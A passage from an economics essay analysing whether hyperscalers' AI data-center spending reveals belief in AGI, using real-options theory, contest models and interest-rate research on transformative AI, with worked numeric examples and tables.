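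Pichai was therefore arguing that a failed investment would lose little money, which can matter as much as the chance of success. In the base example, if the company could recover 70 instead of 20 after a failure, the chance of success it needs would fall from 21% to 9%. His answer didn't mention AGI. The analyst also asked whether progress from AI training was about to stall, and Pichai said other improvements would keep the models progressing even if it did.

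Pichai was defending a much smaller investment than Alphabet's current one. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported capex of $13.2 billion for that quarter, whereas Alphabet plans to spend about $50 billion a quarter in 2026. But the glut the analyst worried about doesn't seem to have arrived. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to strong demand for AI.

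Zuckerberg made a similar argument to the journalist Alex Heath on September 18, 2025, in the podcast interview *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*. When Heath asked about an AI bubble, Zuckerberg called it "quite possible" and compared AI data centers to railroads and fiber-optic cable (Sources, *I saw Meta's new AI lab*). He said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was higher (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). His example was a company that planned for superintelligence in five years when it was possible in three.

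This argument for building early works even if superintelligence is unlikely within three years. Suppose building too early wastes $200 billion and being late costs $1 trillion. Building early is then worthwhile if the chance of superintelligence within three years is above 200/1,200, or about 17%. If being late costs $2 trillion, the threshold is about 9%. Zuckerberg didn't say what he thought being late would cost. He did say that Meta's survival didn't depend on AI, so he expected the company to be able to absorb the loss.

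In an interview published on October 12, 2026, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was preparing to "write this check" for Meta's next commitment, $100 billion or $200 billion, before its leaders had seen the models the money would pay for (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). He asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure it would work. Wang said this wasn't clear at all, according to Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

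This is unusually direct evidence that a hyperscaler's leaders approved a huge investment without being sure of it. However, the $100 billion to $200 billion was an offhand figure that outsiders can't check in Meta's filings. The interview also came out on the day Meta launched Muse Wonder, the first model from its new lab that it considers frontier-class, and leaders whose gamble seems to have paid off may overstate the risk they took. Meta's leaders were worried about whether its models would be good, which is a different question from whether AGI was near.

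Meta's budget doesn't seem to follow Zuckerberg's view of AI progress very closely either. Dina reports that by July 2026 he had told staff that progress on AI agents hadn't accelerated as he expected. Yet by then Meta had raised its capex guidance since the start of the year.

### Is AI winner-take-all?

A 2% chance of winning is enough in the contest model because one company gets the whole $20 trillion. One reason to expect a single winner is that training a model costs about the same however many people use it, so the company with the most users has the lowest training cost per user. Another is that few companies can afford to compete. Zuckerberg puts the price of each gigawatt of AI data centers at $50–60 billion, plus running costs of about $15 billion a year.

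AI that does AI research could also increase a leader's advantage. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg assumes that once models can improve themselves, every competitive lab will have to devote a lot of computing power to this or fall behind (Heath, 2026, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*). If one company is two months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times faster, then by the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken 20 months at the old pace.

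But the rival is only two months behind on the calendar, and will soon make the same progress if its own AI speeds up research just as much. To take the whole prize, the leader would have to use those two months to gain a lasting advantage, such as by signing up most of the customers or buying most of the available chips.

So far, rivals have been able to catch up. Meta's Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception in April 2025. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* discusses a discouragement effect, which can lead competitors who fall behind in a multi-round contest to spend less. Meta instead rebuilt its research team and spent more, and had reached the frontier by October 2026, according to *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). Catching up took about 18 months and a great deal of money, which suggests an industry with a few large competitors. Zuckerberg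 also argued in his August essay that technology leads can be measured in weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026), but he was opposing rules that would delay model releases, so he had a reason to make leads sound short.

Open-weight models are much cheaper than the best models and only months behind them, which makes it harder for a winner to charge high prices. Meta itself adds to this competition. Heath reports that Meta's Muse Glimmer model can run on a single consumer graphics chip, and that in August 2026 the company planned to release the weights of a stronger coding model within weeks.

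The largest customers for computing power also divide their business among suppliers. Wachter and Wachter note that OpenAI has committed to 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips and Anthropic to 5 gigawatts. Anthropic also owes large minimum payments to Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI plans to rent a campus full of Nvidia's systems. This is good evidence against a single winner among cloud companies, but weaker evidence about consumers. Witman reports that people downloaded Meta's Muse app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, so many consumers are willing to try a new assistant. They may find it harder to leave one that has learned a lot about them.

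Much of the profit could also go to companies outside the contest. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out that leading chip companies may already earn large profits from AI while startups selling AI applications struggle to stand out. If Nvidia can charge more whenever the hyperscalers compete harder, it takes some of the profit they are competing for.

The evidence from 2026 favors several strong rivals over one winner, although self-improving AI could change that. Sharing the prize doesn't necessarily reduce spending. If each company gets a share of the $20 trillion in proportion to what it spent, its expected profit is the same as in the lottery, and it still spends $320 billion. But it has a 10% chance of getting $4 trillion instead of a 2% chance of getting $20 trillion.

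Spending falls if companies get part of the prize regardless of their budgets, or if competition passes more of the value to customers. The table shows how likely success would have to be for each of the five companies to keep spending $320 billion.

| What success brings the five companies | Chance of success needed | Each company's chance of a payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion for one winner | 10% | 2% |
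| $20 trillion, shared in proportion to spending | 10% | 10% |
| $20 trillion, half shared equally and half in proportion to spending | 20% | 20% |
| $5 trillion, shared in proportion to spending | 40% | 40% |

In the bottom row, justifying the spending again requires a fairly strong belief in success, but success there is much more ordinary. At a required return of 10%, a $5 trillion prize is equivalent to $500 billion of profit a year for the five companies combined, which they might earn without AGI.

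## What does it mean that the spending is staged and partly reversible?

The analysis so far assumes that each company decides once and pays for the whole investment if it goes ahead. Real companies can often wait, build one part at a time or stop halfway. Economists call these choices real options, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to invest, expand, delay or abandon a project later, once the company knows more. Such options can greatly raise or lower how strongly a company must believe in AGI to justify an investment.

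### Waiting and paying in stages

Take the investment that costs 100 and returns 400 if it succeeds or 20 if it fails. A company that has to invest now or never needs a belief of at least 21%. Suppose instead that it can wait a year, learn whether the project would succeed, and only then decide whether to pay. It has no rivals, and its discount rate is 10%. If it waits, it never pays for a failure, and a success brings it 300 a year later, which is worth about 273 today. Investing at once is better than waiting when

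300*p* − 80(1 − *p*) > 273*p*, or *p* > 80/107 ≈ 75%

A company that sees a 50% chance of success would gain 110 on average by investing now and 136 by waiting, so it should wait even though investing now looks very profitable.

Now suppose the company can pay 20 now for land and power, and pay the other 80 later only if the news is good. To keep the sum simple, ignore discounting and assume that nobody would buy the land and power if the project failed. The company then gains 300 or loses 20, so the first payment is worth making when

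300*p* > 20(1 − *p*), or *p* > 20/320 ≈ 6%

The same project can therefore be evidence of very different levels of confidence. A company that pays the full 100 when it could have waited must be at least 75% confident, while one that has only bought the site may be just 6% confident.

The 6% threshold applies when the company must either buy the site now or give up on the project. If it could buy the same site a year later, it would need a stronger belief to justify buying now. Suppose the site takes a year to prepare, the news arrives during that year, and the discount rate is 10%. Buying now lets the project open a year earlier, but it is better than waiting only if the company's belief is above 45%. An early land purchase is therefore especially weak evidence of belief when good sites are running out, because waiting could mean losing the site.

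Waiting is valuable because the company can't get all its money back after a failure. McDonald and Siegel (1982) point out in a working paper that waiting would be worth nothing if a company could always recover the full cost. The table shows what happens as the investment becomes easier to reverse.

| Amount recovered after a failure | Threshold if now or never | Threshold if the company can wait a year |
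|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 75% |
| 70 | 9% | 52% |
| 90 | 3% | 27% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) shows that a company should invest in a completely reversible project once the project's net cash flow covers the user cost of capital. If the investment is hard to reverse and can be delayed, the company should require a higher net cash flow before investing.

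### How much more than its cost a project should be worth

In practice, news about AI arrives continually, and each year's news leaves some uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, the published version of their paper, studied a company that can invest at any time in a project whose value keeps changing unpredictably. The company should invest once the project's value reaches

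cost × *β*/(*β* − 1)

Here *β* is a number greater than 1. It is the positive solution of

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + (*r* − *y*)*β* − *r* = 0

where *r* is the interest rate and *σ* is the volatility, or the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate *y* is the share of its value that the finished project would pay out each year, which the company gives up by waiting.

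If the interest and payout rates are both 4%, the middle term disappears and the equation becomes *β*(*β* − 1) = 0.08/*σ*². At a volatility of 20%, the right-hand side is 2, so *β* is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. At 40%, *β* falls to about 1.37, and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, calls volatilities of 20% and 30% conservative for many projects.

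*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) explains the rule as a choice between a larger gain and an earlier one. If a company waits for a value 1% higher, the present value of a dollar received then falls by about *β*%. The table shows this tradeoff for a project that costs 100 and is currently worth 100, with a *β* of 2.

| Company invests when the project is worth | Gain at that point | Present value of $1 received then | Value of the plan today |
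|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | $0.44 | 22 |
| 200 | 100 | $0.25 | 25 |
| 300 | 200 | $0.11 | 22 |

The best plan is to wait until the value reaches 200, which matches the formula. The right to invest is worth 25 today, even though investing today would earn nothing. The rule holds even for a risk-neutral company.

If the hyperscalers follow this rule, their spending implies much more optimism than the ordinary NPV calculation does. A constant multiple would cancel out of Wachter and Wachter's factor of 2.7, just as the required return does. But if uncertainty about AI has raised the multiple since 2022, the companies must have expected productivity to grow by a factor of more than 2.7 to build as much as they did.

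### Rivals who may move first

The rule assumes the opportunity will still be there next year. If a rival has a 50% chance of taking the whole market while the company waits, waiting is worth half as much, and the 75% threshold in the base example drops to 33%. The threshold would also drop to 33% if being a year late cut the return on success from 400 to 250.

*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) finds that competition can destroy most of the value of waiting, so companies invest when the NPV is barely above zero. In the base example, that would bring the threshold back to roughly 21%. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) shows that the advantage of moving first can eliminate the value of waiting. If companies' investments also affect each other's profits, uncertainty can even lead them to invest sooner.

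McDonald and Siegel's formula also shows how sensitive the multiple is to this danger. The 1982 version adds the possibility that the project's value suddenly drops to zero, for example because a competitor makes it obsolete. This possibility has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The table uses an interest rate of 4% and assumes that the value otherwise has no trend.

| Yearly chance that the opportunity disappears | Multiple at 20% volatility | Multiple at 40% volatility |
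|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.6 |

It is hard to say which row describes AI. Meta caught up after falling behind, so it didn't lose the opportunity by being late. Being second can even be an advantage. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two companies that each hope to learn from the other's entry, and finds that both wait too long. This could apply to AI models, because a follower can use published research and copy products that have already proved popular. It applies less well to power, since two companies can't use the same grid connection.

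### Long construction times

Waiting also costs more if the project takes a long time to build. A company that starts only after demand has surged will miss the most profitable years of the shortage. If it starts early and demand disappoints, it may be able to stop before it has spent the full budget. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* treats this chance to abandon an unfinished project as a separate option.

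*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) calculated how uncertainty affects investment by a company resembling an electric utility. Greater uncertainty made the company invest later when its plants took one year to build. When they took eight years, uncertainty had much less effect, and could make the company invest slightly earlier and build smaller plants. A 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange had produced a similar reversal. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reworked that model and found that uncertainty always discourages investment if the build time is short enough. With a long build time, some uncertainty encourages investment, but too much still discourages it.

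Getting electricity usually causes the longest delays for AI data centers. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some US regions, and four to seven years for new gas turbines. A solar plant with batteries takes about two years. Its electricity is rarely the cheapest, but in the paper's calculations, the best version would be the cheapest option overall in 85% of US locations after counting the computing lost while waiting for power. If gas turbines arrived faster, the share would be 55%.

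Delaying a single site is expensive but bearable. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million, or just over 5% of its total value. A company with serious doubts about demand might gladly pay that for another year to see how demand develops. If it hurries anyway, it probably has fewer doubts, or fears losing customers or the site.

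### The parts of a data center

A company can buy the parts of a data center at different times, and some parts are easier to resell than others. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, made up of $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar split, with $30 billion of every $44 billion going to computing hardware and the remaining $14 billion covering everything else, including land. The cooling share below comes from Bernstein, an investment research firm, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The lead times for land, buildings, cooling and chips are rough estimates and vary a lot between projects.

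| Part | Share of cost | Lead time | Useful life | Other uses or resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Small | Months | Indefinite | Other buildings, though a remote site may be hard to sell |
| Grid connection | About 5% | Several years | Decades | Factories and other large power users |
| Building and its electrical equipment | About 23% | 1–3 years | Decades for the shell, less for some equipment | Ordinary cloud computing, or another tenant |
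| Cooling | About 4% | About a year | A decade or more, unless new chips need a different system | Little value outside a data center |
| Chips, servers and networking | About 68% | Months, or longer in a shortage | About 6 years | Other computing work, but the value falls quickly |

The cooling system can become obsolete before it wears out. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a rack of older servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts, and ordinary airflow could cool it. A rack of AI chips can use 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and needs liquid cooling. Epoch AI assumes that liquid cooling adds 7–10% to the cost of construction, which would be roughly $150–220 million for this campus. Retrofitting an old building can cost much more than choosing the right system at the start, so a company has a reason to put off designing the cooling until it knows which chips it will use.

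The next table shows what each purchase reveals. It scales the costs of the campus to total 100 and assumes that success still returns 400 and failure returns nothing. Each row also assumes that the company has already paid for the earlier parts and will learn whether the project succeeds before it has to pay for any later ones.

| Next payment | Amount | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5 | 2% |
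| Building and cooling | 27 | 8% |
| Chips and other equipment | 68 | 17% |

If the company had to pay the whole 100 at once, it would need a belief of 25%. Once it has spent the first 32, which it can't recover, it needs a belief of only 17% to justify buying the chips. An outsider should therefore expect a company with an empty data center to buy chips even if it has become too pessimistic to start another campus.

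A company that announces such a campus and pays only for its grid connection has spent 5% of the cost, which buys it a cheap option to build the rest. Most of the hyperscalers' current capex doesn't buy options like this. Most of Alphabet's infrastructure spending, for example, goes to servers and networking equipment, which companies can leave until last, so Alphabet is mainly exercising its options rather than keeping them open.

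### Why companies buy chips late

Chips are the most expensive part of the campus and lose value the fastest. If $5.6 billion of computing equipment lost its value evenly over six years, it would lose about $930 million a year, more than twice the cost of the entire power connection. A company that bought the chips a year before the electricity arrived would lose that amount while the chips earned nothing, and would miss the chance to buy better chips later.

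A company can therefore secure power years ahead and still wait to see how demand develops before it fills the building with chips. During a chip shortage, it may have to order chips long before delivery, which takes away some of this flexibility unless it can cancel or resell the order.

Equipment is hardest to resell when demand has fallen across the industry, which is also when a company most needs to sell it. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant, which can only be used to make steel. Its owner could sell it to another steelmaker, but if demand for steel has fallen, the plant is worth little to the buyer too. AI chips have more uses than a steel plant, but they have the same problem. An AI company that fails because its models are bad may find rivals happy to buy its chips, but if demand for AI falls everywhere, those rivals will be trying to sell chips too.

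Suppose the company in the base example would recover 70 if it failed alone but 20 in an industry-wide slump. Its threshold is 9% if it worries only about failing alone and 21% if it worries only about a slump. If it considers the two kinds of failure equally likely, it expects to recover 45 if it fails, and its threshold is about 15%.

If AGI didn't arrive but demand for ordinary AI held up, used chips could still sell for a reasonable price. So a company that is skeptical of AGI can still expect to get much of its money back, but only if it expects demand for AI to last.

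Even a grid connection could lose value in a slump. It is worth a lot in 2026 because getting a new one takes years. But data centers are a major reason for the wait, and if companies cancelled enough of them, a manufacturer could connect a new factory sooner and would have less reason to buy an old data center campus for its connection.

### Do companies use their options?

Microsoft has used its option to slow down. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that the company had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of US data centers. In April, Microsoft said it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio. But by October it was short of capacity and planning to spend more, which suggests the earlier cuts did not reflect a loss of faith in AI. Cancelling a particular site is weak evidence about a company's overall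 expectations if the company can build somewhere else.

Companies also open large campuses in phases. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus would be running in March 2026 and the whole campus by September 2027. It expected the first phase of Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, with no clear completion date. Phases let a company change or drop later buildings, and Meta's leases give it further chances to leave. Phasing is better evidence of this flexibility than of doubt about demand, because builders who were certain of demand would also work in phases. They can't finish every building at once, and they want to earn money from the first ones.

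Leases provide another way to cut back. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that if demand fell, hyperscalers could move their work out of leased buildings into ones they own. They would still owe rent until they could leave, and the landlords would all be looking for new tenants at the same time.

Companies can also switch capacity from one kind of work to another, as Sundar Pichai argued when he defended Alphabet's spending in 2024. Switching is easier between AI tasks than between AI and ordinary cloud computing. Chips that train models can often run them too, but Van Nieuwerburgh points out that companies can build training campuses in remote places with cheap power, while services that need fast responses work best near their users.

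An AI building is even less suited to ordinary servers. A 200-megawatt campus holds about 2,000 racks of AI chips. The same number of older-style racks, at 10 kilowatts each, would use only 20 megawatts. The building would still work, but the company would have paid for ten times as much power as it needed. Pichai's argument is therefore strongest if Alphabet's other businesses can use AI chips, as search and advertising can.

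The companies that might build power plants for data centers have been much more cautious. PJM, which runs the electricity grid across 13 US states and the District of Columbia, raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, largely because of data centers. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply for that year. The paper attributes this both to the value of waiting and to the effect of new plants on electricity prices, since each one lowers the price its owner gets for power from existing plants. A power company could therefore expect AI demand to keep growing and still decide not to build.

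### Pilots at companies that use AI

Companies that use AI, rather than build data centers for it, can try it on a small scale, which costs even less. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a pilot or wait. Full deployment earns money immediately but may lock the company into a system that captures only part of later progress. A pilot earns nothing at first, but the company learns how to use AI.

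For example, suppose a system costs 120 to install and earns 100 this year. Because AI will have improved, a system installed next year would cost the same but earn 200. A system installed now gets only a fifth of that improvement, so it would earn 120 next year. Ignoring discounting, installing now gains 100 over the two years and waiting gains 80. If AI improves faster, so that a system installed next year would earn 300, installing now gains 120 and waiting gains 180. Running a pilot this year and installing the system next year gains 220, if the pilot costs 20 and makes the company 20% better at using AI.

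A company can thus postpone full deployment because it has come to expect faster progress in AI. Tewari cites a study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the companies were waiting to learn more. The small AI budgets in the surveys of ordinary companies could similarly be funding cautious experiments by people who expect a great deal from AI.

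The model doesn't apply directly to the hyperscalers, because it leaves out competition and covers the cost of fitting AI into an organization. A data center also benefits more from progress in AI models than from progress in chips, because its existing servers can run next year's models but won't become as efficient as next year's chips.

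## Should a firm that expects transformative AI invest more or less?

Premise 6 of the argument from spending is that the sooner leaders expect AGI, the more they want to spend. But leaders who expect AGI soon might want to spend less, because they are waiting for better technology or for several other reasons. Most research on this question is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did.

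A company that expects transformative AI has two main reasons to invest more. Its computing power should earn more once AI can do more valuable work, and owning computing power may bring it a larger share of the wealth that AI creates later. But the same expectation also gives it reasons to invest less:

- Investors may demand a higher return, which makes capital more expensive.
- Faster progress may make today's chips obsolete sooner.
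- Competition may push prices down until customers get most of the gains.
- Governments may tax the profits heavily or seize the company.
- AI may cause a catastrophe that leaves no owners to enjoy the profits.
- Money may matter less to the owners if AI makes them very rich anyway.

### How strong the opposing forces would have to be

The formula for the optimal capital stock gives a rough idea of the balance. With Wachter and Wachter's numbers, an extra server earns 1.93 times as much after a 2.7-fold boom in productivity. If the company sees a 50% chance of a boom next year, it expects the server to earn 1.47 times as much on average. The capital stock it wants then grows by a factor of 1.47^1.5, or about 1.78, which for the whole AI sector is an increase from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion.

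To cancel this, the user cost would have to grow by the same factor of 1.47, from 0.40 to about 0.59. Each dollar of capital would then have to earn about 59 cents a year instead of 40.

Faster obsolescence could go a long way toward that. If chips lose 40% of their value each year instead of 25%, the user cost rises to 0.55, and the company wants

(0.40/0.55)^1.5 ≈ 0.62

times as much capital, a cut of 38%. A company that expected both the faster obsolescence and the 50% chance of a boom would want only 10% more capital than before.

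The table shows how large each opposing force would have to be to cancel the whole 78% by itself.

| Force | Size that cancels the 78% |
|---|---|
| More expensive capital | Required return rises from 15% to 34% |
| Faster obsolescence | Depreciation rises from 25% to 44% a year |
| Competition or taxes | Take 48% of what capital earns after a boom |
| Seizure or catastrophe | 25% chance of losing everything if a boom arrives |
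| Money matters less | A dollar is worth 25% less to the owners after a boom |

The last three rows don't depend on how likely the boom is. For example, a dollar of capital is worth $1.15 after a year without a boom (40 cents of earnings plus 75 cents of remaining value) and $1.52 after a boom. A 25% chance of losing everything lowers the $1.52 to about $1.15, so the company gains nothing on average from the boom. If that chance is higher than 25%, the company wants less capital the more likely it thinks the boom is, which is the reverse of premise 6.

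The larger the productivity jump a company expects, the more it takes to offset the incentive to invest. If productivity rose by a factor of 60, the figure that corresponds to Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the company would want more capital even if it expected to keep only 7% of the earnings. But a larger jump would probably also make extra money less valuable to the owners, because they would be richer. With logarithmic utility, they would have no reason to invest more if the jump also made them six times as rich from other sources.

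### Would capital become more expensive?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief therefore pushes rates up. In the simplest version of the theory,

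real interest rate = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

where *ρ* measures people's impatience and includes the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

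In data from many countries, real interest rates tended to be about half a point higher when forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher. Growth expectations explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, so a lot else affects rates. If the relationship held far outside the range of the data, expected growth of 30% would mean a real interest rate of roughly 17%.

The effect on investment could be very large. If rates rose from 2% to 31% and the required return on AI capital rose by the same 29 points, the user cost would be 0.69. A user cost of 0.59 would be enough to offset an even chance of a 2.7-fold boom.

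But this happens only if investors in general expect transformative AI. In an interview recorded at the end of March (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate in the US at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still within the normal historical range. He concludes that markets don't expect 30% growth any time soon, though he thinks it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%.

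When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, they saw two explanations for low long-term interest rates. Either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it. An executive who accepts their theory and still expects transformative AI soon has to believe that markets are wrong. The executive's company can raise money at rates set by people who don't expect transformative AI soon, so expensive capital isn't a reason for it to invest less.

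### Reasons why interest rates might not rise

The most important objection is that people also save because they are uncertain. Suppose a worker thinks AI is equally likely to triple their income or cut it in half. Their income would rise by 75% on average. But with logarithmic utility, an extra dollar would be worth a third as much to them in the good case and twice as much in the bad case, which averages to about 1.17 times its value today. The worker should therefore save more. Economists call this precautionary saving, and Chow and colleagues accept that enough uncertainty could make interest rates fall even if expected growth rises.

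New products could also keep money valuable. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that if AI will greatly improve what a dollar can buy, people have a reason to save their dollars. Those savings might later buy a cure for a disease that is untreatable today, for example. The argument doesn't apply to the risk of extinction, which would still push rates up.

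A third objection is that the people who get rich from AI may not be the ones who buy safe bonds. The economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to almost zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The equity premium, the extra return investors require to hold shares, rises from 6% to more than 20%. So a risky company's cost of capital can rise sharply while the safe interest rate falls.

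Wachter and Wachter find smaller changes. In their model, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three. If the required return on AI capital rose by the full 3.5 points, desired capital would increase by 57% instead of 78%, so more expensive capital would slow AI investment but not reverse it.

### How bonds respond to new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether news about AI moves interest rates. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds (the returns investors get at current prices) fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

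Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later. So yields fell when AI seemed to be progressing faster, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts.

An earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered fewer releases and gave a more pessimistic interpretation. The table compares the two versions. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or so much abundance that people no longer care what assets they own. The growth figures assume a standard level of risk aversion.

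| | July 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| AI developers | Five, including DeepSeek | Four |
| Average fall in yields | More than 0.12 points | More than 0.1 points for some bonds |
| Implied fall in expected yearly growth, per release | 0.066 points | 0.049 points |
| Or implied fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome | 0.132 points | 0.098 points |
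| Interpretation | Releases may have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects | Investors may take transformative AI seriously, but the direction is unclear |

The statistical evidence is moderately strong. When Andrews and Farboodi look at 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance alone would produce results this extreme about 4% of the time across all 30 dates, and 0.7% of the time across the 17 dates with good news about progress. When they look at 30 trading days on each side, the figures are 13% and 4%. A second test that makes different assumptions gives weaker results.

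It would be odd if good news about AI made investors expect less growth, so the newer version considers other explanations for the fall in government bond yields. AI may shift wealth toward people who save a lot, or increase workers' demand for safe assets. Companies may also borrow less because they delay projects that would be hard to reverse. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern, and yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell too.

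The effect is tiny for a company building data centers. If its required return fell by 0.1 percentage points, it would want only about 0.4% more capital.

### Saving for a share of AI

People might also save more because they want a larger share of what AI produces. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI replaces all human workers when it arrives, and that households receive AI workers in proportion to the capital they own. Each household therefore tries to build up capital before AI arrives. But the total number of AI workers is fixed, so households as a group consume less without getting any more AI workers.

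All this saving lowers what capital earns, but one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Unlike a bond, capital gives its owner a claim on AI workers, so people will hold bonds only if the bonds pay much more.

If this happened, the effect on a company would depend on how it raised money. Investors might accept a low return on shares in an AI company because the shares gave them a stake in the future. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that Chen generated with AI, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In its model, investors buy AI shares as insurance against being displaced by AI. This raises share prices, which should make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money by selling shares.

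A company that relied on debt would face the higher interest rates. If its required return rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, as in Maresca's model, a 50% chance of a boom would increase the amount of capital it wants by 17–40% instead of 78%.

Maresca assumes that wealth will decide who controls AI. Governments could instead share the gains equally, and households would then have no reason to compete for capital.

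### Uncertainty about how far AI will go

Models so far mostly treat the effects of transformative AI as known and calculate how people respond. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, investment in computing power and research lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output can fund more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses the level of investment that maximises the value of people's consumption over time.

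In the basic model, the planner knows how much computing power it takes to automate each task. Users can instead give the planner several possibilities, each with a probability. As the planner trains larger AI systems, it sees how much they automate, rules out the possibilities that don't fit, and adjusts its investment. Uncertainty can reduce or delay investment both because the planner dislikes risk and because it doesn't yet know how much its investment will achieve.

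Wachter and Wachter's formula shows a small version of this effect even for a company that is indifferent to risk. If a 2.7-fold boom next year were certain, the company would want 169% more capital than with no boom. If the chance were 50%, it would want 78% more, slightly less than half that increase.

Even if uncertainty cuts investment a lot, GATE's planner starts from a very high level. Epoch AI reports simulations in which the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 66 times the five hyperscalers' capex that year and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project.

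The hyperscalers could expect transformative AI and still spend much less than GATE's planner. The planner counts the benefits to everyone, while a company counts only those it can keep. GATE also has no competing companies or interest rates, so it leaves out several forces that could hold back a real company's spending.

### Three kinds of company

Companies that sell computing power have the simplest reason to invest more. If AI becomes far more useful, somebody will need their servers, whichever developer has the best model. They mainly worry that the servers will become obsolete quickly or that rivals will build too many.

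A company that builds models could gain far more, but it is also more likely to lose those gains to competitors or the government. Chow and colleagues point out that a government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI. Competition from cheap open-weight models could also eliminate most of its profits.

Other companies may get nothing from the boom. Wachter and Wachter's formula for the rest of the economy doesn't include a boom, so a higher required return can only reduce investment there. These companies' capital lasts longer, and their user cost is only 0.12, compared with 0.40 for an AI company, so adding 3.5 percentage points to the required return affects them much more. Some also face the risk that AI will make their business worthless.

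The table applies the same 3.5-point increase to each kind of company. The AI companies see a 50% chance of a 2.7-fold boom next year.

| Company | Additional assumption | Change in the capital it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sells computing power | Keeps all its earnings after a boom | +57% |
| Builds models | Keeps 40% of its earnings after a boom | −26% |
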